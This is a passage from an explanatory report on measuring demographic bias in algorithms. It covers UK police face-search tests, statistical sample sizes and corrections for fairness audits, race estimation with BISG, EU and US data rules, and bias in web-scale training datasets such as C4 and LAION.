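When police search old images, a false match harms someone in the database who merely resembles the person they want. Most false matches in NPL's test came from the same demographic group as the person in the submitted picture. Who appears in the results therefore depends on which groups the police search for most often, as well as on the algorithm's error rates.

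To separate these effects, NPL estimated who would be the top false match if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. The next table shows the results at a threshold of 0.70, beside each group's share of arrests, calculated from the numbers NPL used.

| | Share of arrests | Share of top false matches |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
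| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

White men made up 4% of the top false matches when NPL assumed equal numbers of searches for each group, but 29% when it used arrest numbers. NPL concluded that who the police search for can matter more than bias in the algorithm. Black women's share of the false matches was still nine times their share of the people arrested. These figures are illustrations, not estimates for the real database, which doesn't hold equal numbers of photographs from each group.

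### Human checks and the replacement algorithm

The Home Office's main defence was that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every possible match, and that police must look for other evidence before acting. NPL tested only the algorithm, so its results can't show how many false matches these checks catch. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, according to Wilding and Boffey, but nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match.

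His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services examined how police use face search at the Home Office's request, and published its report in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage, says that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, and some acted without enough further enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers acted inappropriately because they relied on the results. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that some users submitted blurred pictures or pictures with several faces.

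Police ran 291,341 such searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to inspectorate figures cited in *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software. That is higher than the 56% police recorded before they briefly raised the threshold, though the two figures may not cover the same kinds of search.

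The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia, another face-recognition company. NPL (2025) tested it on photographs from the same collection. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that test, the new algorithm can be highly accurate at settings with no significant differences between groups. That will help only if the police use those settings. In 2024, they abandoned a fairer threshold after a month. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office also announced government plans for an independent watchdog for police use of the technology.

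### How other face-recognition software compares

Tests by NIST, an American agency, suggest that newer algorithms make fewer mistakes on the groups they serve worst. Cognitec's false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors, fell from 1.9% to 0.5% between 2018 and 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. British police might therefore have reduced the disparity by updating their Cognitec software.

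Even the best software still has large relative gaps between groups. CaraComp cites an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists of the top-performing system as of March 2025. The system produced 358 false positives among West African women over 65 for every one among Eastern European men between 35 and 50. A buyer can't tell from this ratio alone how often either group would face a false match. The ratio could be that high because the software hardly ever makes a mistake on the men.

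Other British tests also show that whether an algorithm is judged biased depends on the threshold. NPL's 2023 test of an algorithm from NEC found a significant racial imbalance in false positives only at lower thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. NPL's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* considered thresholds of 50, 55 and 63 for software that scans faces in video, and reported no significant differences between groups at 55 or 63. A supplier that describes its product as unbiased should therefore state the threshold.

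Two tests of the same algorithm can also give different results. Essex Police (2026) compared a Cambridge study and an NPL study of live face recognition. Both found that the software was best at recognising Black men, but the difference was statistically significant only in the Cambridge study. Significance depends on how many people a study tests and how much their results vary, so an auditor should compare the size of the gap in each study before concluding that the two conflict.

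### Choosing a measure from the harm

As in lending and criminal justice, the right measure for a face search depends on whom each kind of mistake hurts and how badly. The error rate among the people exposed to the worse harm usually matters most.

For police searches, that means counting how often people from each group in the database appear as false matches. The false positive rates in NPL's main results are a reasonable substitute, because most false matches are from the same group as the person in the submitted picture. How often the software finds the right person matters too, since a missed match can leave a crime unsolved.

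The next step is to decide how much of one harm is worth accepting to avoid the other. Suppose police run 1,000 searches for people who are in the database and 1,000 for people who are not. Using NPL's rates, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 would have these effects:

| | False positives avoided | Correct matches lost | Matches lost per false positive avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for Black women | 87 | 14 | 0.2 |
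| Searches for white women | 1 | 18 | 18 |
| Searches for all groups | 25 | 16 | 0.6 |

For Black women, the higher threshold avoids about six false positives for every correct match it loses. For white women, it loses about 18 correct matches for every false positive it avoids, although that ratio is uncertain because there were so few false positives. A police force that looked only at the combined figures for all groups would miss this difference and underestimate how much the higher threshold protects Black women. It should choose the threshold after seeing the results for each group, and publish its reasons.

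### When unequal scores reflect differences between populations

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model will generally perform unequally when the groups themselves differ. A gap in error rates therefore doesn't always mean the model is at fault.

Suppose a model predicts an illness from a blood test. The illness affects 5% of patients with a low reading and 60% of those with a high reading. These percentages are the same in groups A and B, but high readings are more common in group B. The best the model can do is predict that everyone with a low reading is well and everyone with a high reading is ill. It will be wrong about 5% of patients with low readings and 40% of those with high readings.

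| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a low reading | 80% | 50% |
| Patients with a high reading | 20% | 50% |
| Error rate of the best possible model | 12% | 22.5% |
| Error rate of a model that predicts everyone is well | 16% | 32.5% |

The best model's error rate is almost twice as high in group B as in group A. For any given reading, the model makes the same prediction and is equally accurate in both groups, so the gap comes entirely from the groups' different mixes of readings. Because the groups differ in noise, closing the gap would require either a more informative test or worse predictions for group A.

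Pfohl and colleagues check for such an explanation by comparing each group's result with a reweighted result for the whole population. In this example, the auditor would give patients with high readings more weight until they made up half the total, as they do in group B. The best model's error rate for this reweighted population is 22.5%, the same as for group B, so the different mix of readings explains the whole gap.

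What an auditor should control for depends on how the groups differ. The auditor should control for the model's inputs, such as the blood reading, if people with the same inputs have the same chance of illness in each group. If the illness produces the same symptoms in both groups but is more common in one, the auditor should control for whether patients are ill. That works only if the model doesn't use group membership. When neither condition holds, the auditor can control for the model's score, which tests whether a given score means the same risk in each group.

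Pfohl and colleagues tried this on American census data, using models to predict who earned more than $50,000 and who had public health insurance. Differences in the inputs explained more of the performance gaps between racial and ethnic groups for income than for insurance. In the insurance task, adding race or ethnicity as an input improved predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that the relationship between the other inputs and insurance coverage differed by group.

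Controlling for differences can also hide a real fault. The model in the last row of the table predicts that everyone is well, so it misclassifies 60% of patients with high readings. Its error rate is 10 percentage points higher than the best model's for group B, but only 4 points higher for group A. Yet among patients with the same reading, its error rate is the same in both groups, so a controlled comparison shows no gap. Pfohl and colleagues recommend reporting controlled results alongside the ordinary ones. An auditor should also check whether a better model is available.

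The method also assumes that the labels are accurate and that the data represents the people the model will serve. If sicker members of one group are missing from the records, both the ordinary and the controlled comparison may be misleading unless the auditor knows how people came to be included. Controlling for recorded costs also would not have corrected the health algorithm that used low spending as a sign of good health.

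NPL ruled out some of these explanations in its face-search test by photographing its volunteers in the same ways and searching a balanced database. Age can explain very little of the racial gap in false positives, although NPL did not publish results for age and ethnicity combined. At the 0.80 threshold, the false positive rate was 0.1% for volunteers aged 42 and over and 5.2% for those aged 21 to 29, so age could account for some of the gap if the white volunteers were older on average. But only about 100 of the 401 volunteers were 42 or over. Even if all of them were white, another 68 white volunteers were younger, and their false positive rate could not have been much above 0.1%, compared with 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers.

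## How can a company test groups that are small or not recorded?

To compare error rates, a company needs enough people from each group and a record of who belongs to which. When a group is small, a test can miss a serious gap. When nobody has recorded people's groups, the company has to ask people, estimate their groups or find someone else who has the data, and each option can distort the comparison.

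### How many people a test needs

Suppose a hospital's model for detecting a disease misses 10% of the people who have it in group A and 20% in group B. The hospital can only estimate these rates from a sample, and by chance the sample may show a much larger gap or none at all.

The significance level of a test is how often it would report a gap if the two groups really had equal error rates. Auditors usually choose 5%. Statistical power is the chance that the test detects a real gap of a given size, and 80% is a common aim. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a general formula for the number of people required. With equal samples from two groups whose error rates are *a* and *b*, the number from each group is

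*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*b* − *a*)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For rates of 10% and 20%, *n* is 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.01, or 196. The hospital therefore needs about 200 people with the disease from each group, and it would still have a one in five chance of missing the gap.

For a fixed sample, the formula also gives the smallest detectable difference, which is the smallest gap the test has an 80% chance of finding. The table assumes that group A's false negative rate is 10%.

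| People with the disease tested in each group | Group B's false negative rate at the smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|
| 30 | 39% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 25% |
| 200 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 14% |

The figures for the smallest samples are rough, but they show that "no significant difference" can be weak evidence that the model works equally well for both groups. With 30 people from each group, the model could miss three times as many patients in group B as in group A, and the test would often fail to detect the difference.

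Even a model that makes no mistakes on a small group may have a high error rate. If it makes none on 30 people with the disease, its actual false negative rate could still be nearly 10%, because a model that misses 9.5% of patients has a 5% chance of getting 30 in a row right. As a rule of thumb, *n* cases without a mistake are compatible with an error rate of up to 3/*n*, so it takes about 300 such cases to show that the rate is below 1%. The invented diabetes dataset had only 12 high-risk older people in group B. A model that found all 12 could still be missing 22% of such patients.

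### Finding enough people

Only people who have the disease count towards a false negative rate. If 10% of the population has it and 5% belongs to group B, one person in 200 is a group B member with the disease. A random sample would need about 40,000 people to include 200 such people.

That sample would also include about 3,800 people outside group B who have the disease. The estimate of group A's rate would be so precise that about 130 people from group B would give 80% power. Finding those 130 would still take a random sample of about 26,000.

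Oversampling cuts the number of people the hospital needs from 40,000 to 4,000. If it picks 2,000 people from each group, it can expect about 200 with the disease in each. It then has to reweight the results if it wants an error rate for the whole population. Singh and colleagues point out that equal samples aren't always the most efficient, since the group with more variable results should supply more people. Here the best split is about 165 people with the disease from group A and 220 from group B, but that saves only about seven people, so an equal split is a reasonable default.

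To plan the sample, the hospital needs rough estimates of the error rates, which it can take from the training data, an earlier audit or a small pilot. Some tests also need fewer people than others. In Singh and colleagues' example of a model that predicts income, comparing true positive rates required about 1.6 times as many people as comparing selection rates.

A company that treats "no significant difference" as a pass has an incentive to run small tests. Singh and colleagues suggest that internal auditors could reverse the burden of proof by assuming that the gap exceeds some tolerance, such as five percentage points, unless the data shows otherwise. A company that tests too few people would then usually fail. If the model really misses 10% of patients in both groups, the same formula shows that the test needs about 565 people with the disease from each group for an 80% chance of passing.

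Some groups are so small that no result could prove a disparity. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates the lowest refusal rate that would be significant evidence of bias for a group of a given size. For example, a lender that refuses 90% of all applicants could refuse all 28 members of a small group without the result being significant. The chance of that happening without bias is 0.9²⁸, or 5.2%, just above the usual 5% threshold. If the lender refused half of all applicants, five refusals out of five would be significant.

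### Intersecting groups and repeated tests

Combining characteristics quickly makes groups smaller. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands give 40 combinations. If an ethnic group that makes up 5% of the population divides evenly by sex and age band, each of its eight subgroups is about 0.6% of the population. If 10% of people in one of these subgroups have the disease, a random sample would need 320,000 people to include 200 of them with it.

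Small groups also produce more extreme results by chance. Suppose a company tests a model on 40 groups, each with 30 people who have the disease. Even if the model's true false negative rate is 10% for every group, there is about a two in three chance that at least one group will show a rate of 23% or more.

Significance tests have the same problem. If an auditor runs 40 independent tests at the 5% level and no real gaps exist, two will show a gap on average, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.125%. But the hospital would then need about 414 people with the disease from each group instead of 196.

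The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps an auditor reports. Each test produces a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if the groups were equal. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5% divided by the number of tests, the second with twice that, and so on. The auditor reports every gap up to and including the last one whose p-value is at or below its limit.

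With five tests and p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.025, 0.20 and 0.60, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The first three gaps are significant under this method, while only the first would be under Bonferroni.

Either correction makes it harder to detect a real gap, so a company could hide an important one by adding dozens of trivial comparisons. It is better to choose a few groups and errors in advance, based on the potential harm, and to treat the other comparisons as leads to check with new data.

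Another approach is to estimate a small group's error rate partly from data on similar groups. For example, a Bayesian model might estimate the error rate for older women in group B using data on older women in other groups and younger women in group B. According to *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), such estimates can be more accurate than the raw rates but don't allow the same statistical analysis as a confidence interval, the range of values that fits the data. They can also hide the failures an intersectional test is meant to find. If the audited system does badly on only one combination of traits, using data from similar groups will make the estimated error rate for that combination too low.

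### Three explanations for a clean result

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested an audit procedure on invented patients. Because they built the disparities into the data themselves, they could see when the audit missed one. They point out that a clean result has three possible explanations, which the audit's output doesn't distinguish: there is no disparity, the wrong variables were tested, or the group was too small.

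The researchers simulated 16 diseases, with 12,000 patients for each, and repeated the simulation with three random cohorts. The models' inputs included none of the 15 social characteristics under test, such as race, income and insurance, but other variables acted as proxies for them. The researchers measured each disparity as the gap in true positive rates or the gap in false positive rates, whichever was larger, and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The table shows four of the 15 characteristics.

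| | Average gap (percentage points) | Positive cases in the smallest group | Smallest detectable gap | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 27 | 9 | 60 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 19 | 123 | 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 11 | 30 | 33 | 0 of 16 |
| Sex | 3 | 149 | 15 | 0 of 16 |

The gap by race was larger than the gap by food security, but it was significant for fewer diseases because one racial group had only about nine positive cases. The test found no significant gap by age or sex. The result for sex was correct, because the researchers had built in no disparity by sex. The result for age was inconclusive, because the average gap was 11 points and the test could reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more.

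The smallest detectable gap is only a rough guide. Race was significant for most diseases even though its gap was less than half that size. But when Roy and colleagues divided each characteristic's gap by the smallest detectable gap for that characteristic, the rank correlation between gap size and the number of significant results rose from 0.56 to 0.78 across the 15 characteristics.

The largest gap, 70 points, was between groups defined by both race and insurance. The smallest of these groups had 30 to 45 patients. The researchers had not planned a significance test for the combined groups, so they did not claim the gap as a finding.

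KAISEN also includes a diagnostic that tries to identify the cause of a disparity. It replaces the disadvantaged group's values in the suspected proxy columns with those of a reference group and measures how much the predictions change. It then checks whether predictions and labels disagree more often in the disadvantaged group than elsewhere. Finally, it compares both results with those from a matched dataset that has no built-in disparity and returns one of three findings: the model relies on misleading proxies, the labels are unreliable, or there is no material disparity.

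When each dataset had at most one cause and the researchers gave the diagnostic the right proxy columns, it was correct in all 144 cases. They then gave it unrelated columns in 48 cases where the model did rely on misleading proxies, and it identified none of them. In 36 cases it reported no material disparity, and in the other 12 it attributed the problem to the labels, which would have led a company to fix the wrong thing. The output included no warning that the columns were wrong.

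It was also at best half right when both causes were present, because it could name only one. It named the model in 21 cases and the labels in 27.

Roy and colleagues recommend choosing and justifying the proxy columns before the audit begins, then publishing each group's number of positive cases and smallest detectable gap beside the result. Their numbers do not describe real patients, and a real hospital would find the audit harder because it never knows the true cause.

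A company can also collect more results after launch, and KAISEN tested this too. A monitor processed results in batches of 1,200 patients and added up increases in the gap between uninsured or publicly insured patients and privately insured ones. At its middle setting, it caught 40 of 48 disparities that the researchers introduced partway through, but raised 27 false alarms. All the false alarms came from one of the three random cohorts, and seven of the eight missed disparities came from another. A company that tunes such a monitor on one population therefore can't assume it will work on the next.

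### Asking people which group they belong to

If a company has no record of people's groups, the simplest solution is to ask them. Pymetrics, which sold game-based hiring tests, used the race that candidates reported. But some people will decline to answer, and the results will be misleading if they tend to get different decisions from those who do answer.

In an invented example, an employer selects 500 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 300 of 1,000 from group B, which gives an impact ratio of 0.6. It asks applicants about their ethnicity after announcing its decisions. In group A, 80% of both successful and rejected applicants answer. In group B, 80% of successful applicants answer, but only 40% of rejected applicants do.

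| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected applicants who answer | 400 | 240 |
| Rejected applicants who answer | 400 | 280 |
| Measured selection rate | 50% | 46% |
| True selection rate | 50% | 30% |

The measured impact ratio is 0.92, so a severe disparity barely shows. The employer could have spotted the problem by comparing its selection rates for people who answered (48%) and people who did not (24%).

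If the employer asks before making its decision, the decision can't affect who answers. The employer should also keep the answers from the people and software choosing candidates, and tell applicants that it does so. People who expect discrimination may still decline to answer.

A company that can't ask its customers can recruit volunteers instead, as the National Physical Laboratory did for its face-search test. The company can easily oversample small groups because it chooses whom to invite, but volunteers may differ from customers.

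### Estimating race from surname and address

American companies often estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname with the racial make-up of their neighbourhood. *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (Greengard and Gelman, 2023) reports that Meta announced a BISG-based system for reducing racial bias in how it delivers adverts as part of a settlement with two federal departments.

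For a person with surname *s* in area *g*, *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) gives the formula as

P(race | *s*, *g*) ∝ P(*s* | race) × P(race | *g*)

The first term on the right is the share of people of that race who have the surname, and the second is the share of the area's residents who are of that race. Both come from the US census. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step is to scale the results for all races to add up to 1.

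Take an invented surname that belongs to two in every 10,000 people in group A and eight in every 10,000 in group B. In a neighbourhood that is 70% group A and 30% group B, the calculation is:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the surname, per 10,000 | 2 | 8 |
| Share of the neighbourhood | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Product | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Probability | 1.4 / 3.8 = 37% | 2.4 / 3.8 = 63% |

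Someone with the same surname in a neighbourhood that is 90% group A would have only a 31% chance of belonging to group B.

The formula assumes that among people of the same race, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated. This is often untrue. For example, the category "Asian" includes people of Chinese and Vietnamese descent, who tend to have different surnames and may live in different places. Greengard and Gelman try to correct for this by adding data from state voter files on which surnames are common in which areas.

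The census data BISG uses also leaves out many minority surnames, because it lists only surnames that occur at least 100 times, and the census often undercounts minority groups. A later version of BISG adds first names. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) also cites criticism that BISG's six categories are too broad to show which groups face distinct disparities.

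### How estimated groups distort a disparity

Even accurate probabilities of group membership can give the wrong disparity. In an invented example, a lender has 1,000 applicants with an 80% chance each of belonging to group B, and 1,000 with a 20% chance each. These probabilities are exactly right, so the first set contains 800 people from group B and the second contains 200. In both sets, the lender approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, so it approves 440 people in the first set and 560 in the second.

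An auditor could assign each person to their most likely group, or count someone with an 80% chance of belonging to group B as 0.8 of a person in group B and 0.2 in group A.

| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 0.67 |
| Most likely group | 56% | 44% | 12 points | 0.79 |
| Weighted by probability | 53.6% | 46.4% | 7.2 points | 0.87 |

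Both methods mix people from the two groups, which makes the groups look more alike. The weighted method raises the impact ratio above 0.8. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) warns that standard methods often underestimate disparities in this way.

Guessing applicants' groups can also exaggerate gaps in approval rates. Suppose 80% of group A applicants live in one neighbourhood and 80% of group B applicants live in another. The lender approves 60% of applicants in the first neighbourhood and 40% in the second, regardless of group. The true approval rates are then 56% for group A and 44% for group B, a gap of 12 points. Assigning everyone to their most likely group gives a gap of 20 points, while weighting each applicant by the probability of belonging to each group gives the correct 12. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) examines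 this kind of estimation in fair lending, where it matters most because lenders seldom know applicants' race.

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* proposes a correction called BIRDiE. It assumes that surname affects the outcome only through its association with race. In the first example, if the two sets lived in the same area and differed only in surname, this would give two equations:

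0.2*a* + 0.8*b* = 0.44

0.8*a* + 0.2*b* = 0.56

where *a* and *b* are the approval rates for the two groups. The solution is 60% for group A and 40% for group B, which is correct. BIRDiE applies the same idea to many surnames and places at once. But the assumption fails if loan officers react to the surname itself, for example by refusing people whose names sound foreign.

Estimating who belongs to a group causes more trouble when the group is small. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 people with a disease belong to group B and the rest belong to group A. A method that correctly identifies 90% of group B and wrongly assigns 5% of group A to it will label 925 people as group B, 475 of whom belong to group A. If the model misses the disease in 10% of patients in group A and 20% in group B, the measured gap will be about five points instead of ten. Detecting a five-point gap takes about 680 patients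 from each group, more than three times as many as detecting a ten-point gap.

It is safer to use BISG to choose whom to ask about their group. A company can invite more people whose area or surname suggests a particular group, then rely on their own answers. The people it reaches this way may not be typical of the group, since members of a minority who live among people of other groups are less likely to be invited.

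### Bounds on the true gap

An auditor who doesn't want to rely on these assumptions can calculate the highest and lowest gaps that fit the data. In the lending example, the first set contains 200 people from group A and 800 from group B, and the lender approved 440 in total. It must have approved between 240 people from group B, if it approved everyone from group A, and 440, if it approved no one from group A. In the second set, it could have approved anywhere from none to all of the 200 people from group B.

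The approval rate for group B is therefore between 24% and 64%. Group A's rate could be anywhere from 52 points higher than group B's to 28 points lower, so the data can't show which group the lender favours.

Better information about people's groups narrows the range. If the probabilities were 95% and 5% instead of 80% and 20%, and the true approval rates stayed the same, the gap would have to be between 8 and 28 points in favour of group A. An auditor could then establish a disparity without knowing anyone's group for certain. These bounds still depend on accurate probabilities, and the auditor would have to widen them to allow for sampling error.

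### Leaving the group records with someone else

Sometimes another organisation, such as a public agency or a university, already records which groups people belong to or can collect this information more easily than the company. The company sends that organisation a coded list of decisions and outcomes. The organisation matches the list to its records and returns only the totals for each group, so the company never learns any individual's race or religion.

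This works best for large groups. If a group has three members and the lender refused all of them, the total reveals what happened to each person. The organisation could withhold totals for groups of fewer than ten, but then nobody would test the smallest groups. It could instead add random noise to the totals, but changing a count by five alters the rate by half a percentage point in a group of 1,000 and by 25 points in a group of 20.

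VU Amsterdam's *Fairness versus Privacy* argues that investigating fairness requires sensitive data, and that researchers have not studied privacy-preserving alternatives enough. Before relying on one of these alternatives, a company should find out how small a group the method can still test.

### What EU and US rules allow

European data-protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so a company can usually test for bias by sex or age under the ordinary rules. The AI Act's exception for bias testing originally covered only providers of "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring and credit.

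The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that exception with Article 4a, which also covers organisations that deploy high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the final agreement restored a stricter standard that lets a company use the data only where "strictly necessary".

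The company must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect people's privacy, for instance by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the company documents that access.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
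- The company records why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

Some of these conditions make it harder to test small groups. A company may need several years of records to collect enough people, but it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. The ban on access by others also seems to prevent a company that relies on Article 4a from giving its ethnicity records to an outside auditor. It is less clear how the ban applies when a separate organisation collects the records itself and returns only totals.

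Article 4a permits testing but doesn't require the newly covered companies to do any. Providers of high-risk systems will have to look for bias, but the same European Union regulation postponed that duty to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the regulation's preamble, the permission should apply earlier so that providers can prepare.

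In the United States, lenders generally may not ask applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The exceptions include legally required monitoring and a "self-test" of the lender's own compliance, according to *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*, guidance from the FDIC, a federal bank regulator. Outside those exceptions, lenders checking for racial disparities have to rely on estimates such as BISG.

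Federal credit rules now give lenders less reason to check. The rule that removed the effects test in July 2026 also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the changes on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders to continue disparate-impact analysis, because other laws still allow disparate-impact claims.

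## What changes when the training data is much of the web?

Chatbots and image generators learn from a large part of the public web, where the checks that suit a hospital's or lender's records are mostly impractical. A language model trains by predicting the next word, so the text itself provides the labels. An image model learns from pictures and their captions. Few of these records identify the writer or the people pictured, so a developer can't simply count people by group.

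### Why nobody can check every record

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the first audits of a web-scale dataset, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4). C4 contains 365 million English documents from an April 2019 copy of the web. One person working full time would need about 500 years to read it at ten seconds a document, and some newer collections hold billions of documents.

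Auditors can estimate how common a large category is to within about three percentage points by checking a random sample of 1,000 documents, but a sample that size can miss a small category entirely. A classifier used in the audit labelled only 0.07% of C4 as African American English, so the sample would contain fewer than one such document on average. Auditors therefore run software over the whole collection, and the software's mistakes affect their results.

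### What is online and what filters remove

Some groups are scarce in web text even before it is filtered. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a minority of users produces most web content, and that people from rich Western countries are overrepresented in that minority. When Dodge and colleagues located the servers hosting 175,000 C4 pages, 51.3% were in the United States. Nigeria, with tens of millions of English speakers, had 0.03% as many pages as the US. The real gap may be smaller, because many websites use servers abroad.

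Developers then filter the text they collect. C4's creators discarded every document containing a word from a blocklist originally compiled to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. According to Dodge and colleagues, this removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. Only about 31% of the discarded documents were on largely sexual topics, and others concerned medicine, law or same-sex marriage.

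Many developers now use filters that judge whole documents. Some measure how closely a document resembles a reference such as Wikipedia, some use a small classifier trained to recognise good writing, and others use a language model to rate it. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 automated filters and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a reference, so using formal writing as the standard doesn't always produce the expected bias.

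Deas and colleagues also measured how much African American Language survived in 12 collections. It made up 0.18% of documents in a lightly filtered one and 0.0009% in one restricted to educational pages. Even these figures may be too high, because when three native speakers read texts that the classifier had picked out of C4, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the rest were search terms and lists of rap artists. Dodge and colleagues used the same classifier, so their 42% probably applies to a mixture of the dialect and text that resembles it.

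Keeping more of this text would not necessarily represent its speakers better. The native speakers judged that about a quarter of the dialect texts left in C4 reinforced stereotypes, although they agreed on this no more often than chance would predict. Some of the texts were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect.

Filters can also remove text about a group, whoever wrote it. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) found that training-data filters flagged mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans too often, as did guardrails, which screen a finished model's inputs or outputs. Human reviewers would have kept 88.5% of what the training-data filters flagged.

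### Audits of images and captions

LAION, a series of public datasets, pairs web images with their captions. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, 2023) compared a version with 400 million pairs to one with two billion. Hateful content, measured by a "Hate Content Rate", was nearly 12% higher in the larger version. Filtering out unsafe images left some harmful captions behind because the filter examined only the images. A larger dataset can also contain less variety than its size suggests. Nearly 30% of the English pairs in the two-billion version were duplicates, according to *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023).

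Those audits couldn't show who was in most of the pictures. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) set out to label everyone in the smaller dataset. They had three models guess the gender and race of people in a sample, then trained classifiers on the cases where the models agreed. The classifiers labelled nearly 200 million people. On race, the classifier agreed with human reviewers about as often as the reviewers agreed with each other.

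About 42% of the people appeared to be men and 35% women. Girrbach and colleagues then looked for 63 crime-related words in the captions. People who appeared Middle Eastern were about three times as common in the matching images as in the dataset overall. People who appeared Black were 51% more common, and people who appeared White were 22% less common. These labels describe appearance, and the classifier could not assign a race to more than half of the people.

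### Tracing bias from the data to the model

Finding a bias in the data and a similar one in a model doesn't prove that the first caused the second. Dodge and colleagues found that a language model trained on C4 associated "Jewish" with positive answers and "Arab" with negative ones. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally charged words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The difference in the data runs in the same direction as the model's bias, but Dodge and colleagues say they did not establish a causal link.

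Girrbach and colleagues tested the connection between training data and gender bias across more than 2,000 words for social roles and traits, such as "sailor". For each word, they calculated the share of women in LAION images whose captions used it. They compared this share with how strongly CLIP, the image-matching model, associated the word with women, and with how often Stable Diffusion, an image generator, drew a woman when prompted with the word. A straight-line fit on the share of women in the images explained roughly 60–70% of the variation in the models' gender bias.

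This is the strongest evidence here that a model's bias follows its data, but it doesn't mean balancing the images would remove 60–70% of the bias. Even a model that doubled every imbalance in its data would fit a straight line perfectly. Researchers would have to change the data and retrain the model to measure cause and effect. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't white.

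After this first stage, known as pretraining, developers train models further. People rate a model's answers, and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This can reduce a bias learned from the web, reverse it or add a new one, depending on what the raters reward. Developers of image models sometimes use automatic scorers instead of people to choose training images and to reward outputs. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) warns that simple tests of these scorers on artificial images can get both the size and the direction of a bias wrong.

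### Testing a model by changing a name

Outsiders who can't see the training data can still test a model for bias by changing one detail of an input and comparing the model's answers. The method comes from experiments in which researchers sent employers matching job applications under different names. According to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), employers in one such experiment, with some 83,000 applications, were 2.1 percentage points less likely to contact applicants with distinctively Black names.

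In a hypothetical example, an auditor gives a model each of 1,000 résumés twice, once with a name associated with group A and once with a name associated with group B.

| | Invited under B's name | Rejected under B's name |
|---|---|---|
| Invited under A's name | 270 | 50 |
| Rejected under A's name | 20 | 660 |

The selection rate is 32% (320 of 1,000) under A's names and 29% under B's. The impact ratio is 0.91, which would pass the four-fifths rule. But the qualifications are identical, so any consistent gap comes from the names.

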